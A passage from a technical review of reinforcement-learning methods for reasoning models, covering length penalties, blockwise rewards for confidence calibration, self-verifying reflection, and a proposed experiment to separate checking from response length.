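$$\frac{L}{\bar L} = \frac{(1+\alpha)/p - 1}{\alpha}$$

With α at 0.33, when half the answers to a question are right, training makes a right answer less likely only if it is more than about five times the average length. When 15 of 16 are right, that threshold falls to about 1.27 times the average, so a right answer that is 30% longer than average because of a check becomes less likely.

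Li and colleagues recognise that they can't protect every right answer. They choose the largest α for which a top-scoring response of average length almost always has an advantage of at least zero, and they drop groups in which every response gets the maximum reward.

In mathematics experiments, GR3 shortened responses without lowering accuracy. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B trained with GR3 scored 94.0% on MATH-500 using 1,764 tokens, compared with 92.1% and 5,006 tokens when trained with GRPO. On the 2024 AIME, it scored 60.1% using 7,923 tokens with GR3, compared with 57.1% and 11,079 tokens with GRPO.

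The method also worked with a reward model. Qwen3-8B's responses on Arena-Hard averaged 1,171 tokens before training, 2,343 after GRPO and 1,178 after GR3, and GR3 scored highest. These results show that a model can improve without writing more, but not whether it checked its work as often. Li and colleagues advise watching for overly short responses in safety-critical uses where verification requires exhaustive reasoning.

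### Sending each reward to the tokens it concerns

All these methods still give every token in a response the same advantage, so a reward for an accurate verdict also reinforces any padding in the solution before it. *Blockwise Advantage Estimation for Multi-Objective RL with Verifiable Rewards* (Pavlenko, Golubev and colleagues, 2026) splits each response into blocks and gives each block its own advantage. In the main example, the first block contains the solution, and the second contains the model's analysis of it and a confidence between 0 and 1. The advantage for the first block's tokens depends on whether the solution is correct, and the advantage for the second's depends on how accurate the stated confidence is.

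The second block needs a suitable comparison, because it is easier to state an accurate confidence after some solutions than after others. Pavlenko and colleagues compare each confidence report only with those that follow solutions with the same outcome:

$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{|G_o|}\sum_{j \in G_o} r_j$$

Here r is the confidence reward, and G_o is the set of responses in the group whose solutions are right, or the set whose solutions are wrong. In the following example, the reward is the negative squared error of the confidence.

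| Solution | Confidence | Reward | Advantage over the whole group | Advantage over the same outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.9 | −0.01 | +0.27 | +0.04 |
| Right | 0.7 | −0.09 | +0.19 | −0.04 |
| Wrong | 0.6 | −0.36 | −0.09 | +0.14 |
| Wrong | 0.8 | −0.64 | −0.37 | −0.14 |

Comparing each report with the whole group reinforces both reports on right solutions, including the less accurate one, whereas comparing only reports on solutions with the same outcome reinforces the more accurate report in each pair. But if only one solution in a group is wrong, its report has nothing to be compared with and gets an advantage of zero, so the model learns nothing from its verdict on that solution.

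To test the comparison, Pavlenko and colleagues had a model write 32 confidence reports after the same solution, which gives a good estimate of the expected reward. Comparing reports with the same outcome came closest to that estimate. Across the main experiments, their method was about as accurate and well calibrated as RLCR, an earlier method that adds the two rewards. Separating the rewards by block saves developers from designing a combined reward, but it did not clearly improve the results.

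Splitting the response into blocks stops the confidence reward from directly reinforcing padding in the solution, but padding in the second block still gets the same advantage as a real check there. The method also averages over the tokens in each block, which brings back GRPO's weaker penalty on long failures. The confidence reward can still change the solution, because the model uses the same parameters to write both blocks. In *JudgeRLVR*, training on verdicts alone affected how the model later learned to write solutions.

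A block can also be as small as a single step. Yu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning*, trained tiny models, with 1 to 16 million parameters, on multiplication and Sudoku. The model labels each step as accepted or rejected after writing it, and if it rejects the step, it tries again from the same point.

Suppose the model takes a wrong step, rejects it, takes a right one and reaches the right answer. GRPO would reinforce the wrong step along with everything else, so the model could learn to make mistakes and then catch them. Yu and colleagues therefore removed the advantage from rejected steps and kept it for the labels. They say that without this change, training could make the model rely too much on reflection and write unnecessarily long reasoning, but they give no figures for the effect.

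Removing that incentive did not make the checks more accurate overall. After GRPO, the models rejected fewer right steps but accepted more wrong ones. Yu and colleagues suggest that this happened because rejecting a right step uses up part of a limited number of attempts. In their simplified model of a problem that needs n steps, the expected number of attempts is

$$\frac{n}{\mu(1-e_-) + (1-\mu)e_+}$$

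where μ is the chance that a proposed step is right, e₋ is the chance of rejecting a right step, and e₊ is the chance of accepting a wrong one. The table applies the model to a ten-step problem with μ at 0.8 and no limit on attempts.

| Right steps rejected | Wrong steps accepted | Expected attempts | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 20% | 16.7 | 50% |
| 10% | 40% | 12.5 | 35% |

The more lenient checks save about four attempts but let more errors through. A limit on attempts acts as a length control, and here the model can meet it by checking less strictly.

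### An experiment to test separation

To test whether developers can increase checking without increasing other text, researchers could train four copies of the same model: one with a checking reward, one with a length control, one with both and one with neither. All four would use the same questions, outcome reward and number of updates. The table shows what one idealised update would do in the constructed example of four response types, with a bonus of 1 for a check and the length penalty of 0.30 per thousand tokens.

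| Added to the outcome reward | Change in checking rate | Change in length | Change in length outside checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Checking reward | +2.5 points | +55 tokens | +30 tokens |
| Length penalty | −1.6 points | −55 tokens | −39 tokens |
| Both | +0.9 points | 0 | −9 tokens |

In these figures, which leave out the effect of the outcome reward, the effects of the two terms are additive. If they weren't in a real experiment, the cause could be GRPO's rescaling or a change in the model's behaviour during training. A checking reward that changed only its target would raise the checking rate by the same amount with or without the length control, and would leave the last column unchanged.

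The researchers would need four measurements:

- **Errors caught.** The starting model writes a first answer to each test question, and all four trained models continue from it. They then face the same errors, so a model can't look better at checking just because its first answers improved.
- **Right answers spoiled.** The same test shows how often each model changes a right answer to a wrong one.
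- **Length outside the checks.** Counting these tokens requires the model to mark its checks, or a reliable reader to find them.
- **Accuracy at equal token budgets.** The researchers stop every response at, say, 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 tokens and ask for an answer. If a model does better only because it writes more, its advantage should disappear.

They would also need several runs of each kind. In RIVER, scores had a standard deviation of 1.2 points across runs. With three runs per condition and the same variation, the estimate of how much the length control changes the effect of the checking reward would have a standard error of about 1.4 points, so a one-point change would be too small to detect.

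GDPO's mathematics experiment tests all four combinations of gating and normalisation, but has no checking reward. Three studies from earlier sections come closer, but each is missing one of the four combinations. REA-RL has no run that uses its reflection term without a length reward. SRPO has no run that leaves out both its length term and its reward for a reflection's effect on the answer, and ARLCP has none that leaves out both its marker penalty and its length penalty.

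Of the three studies, SRPO comes closest to rewarding real checking because it rewards a reflection for its effect, but its length term encourages longer responses instead of limiting them. Adding a reflection term to the length term raised accuracy in all three, even though REA-RL discourages responses with too few reflection markers and ARLCP penalises the markers. None of the three reports how many errors the model caught or how many right answers it changed to wrong ones, so we can't tell from their accuracy figures whether it became better at checking.
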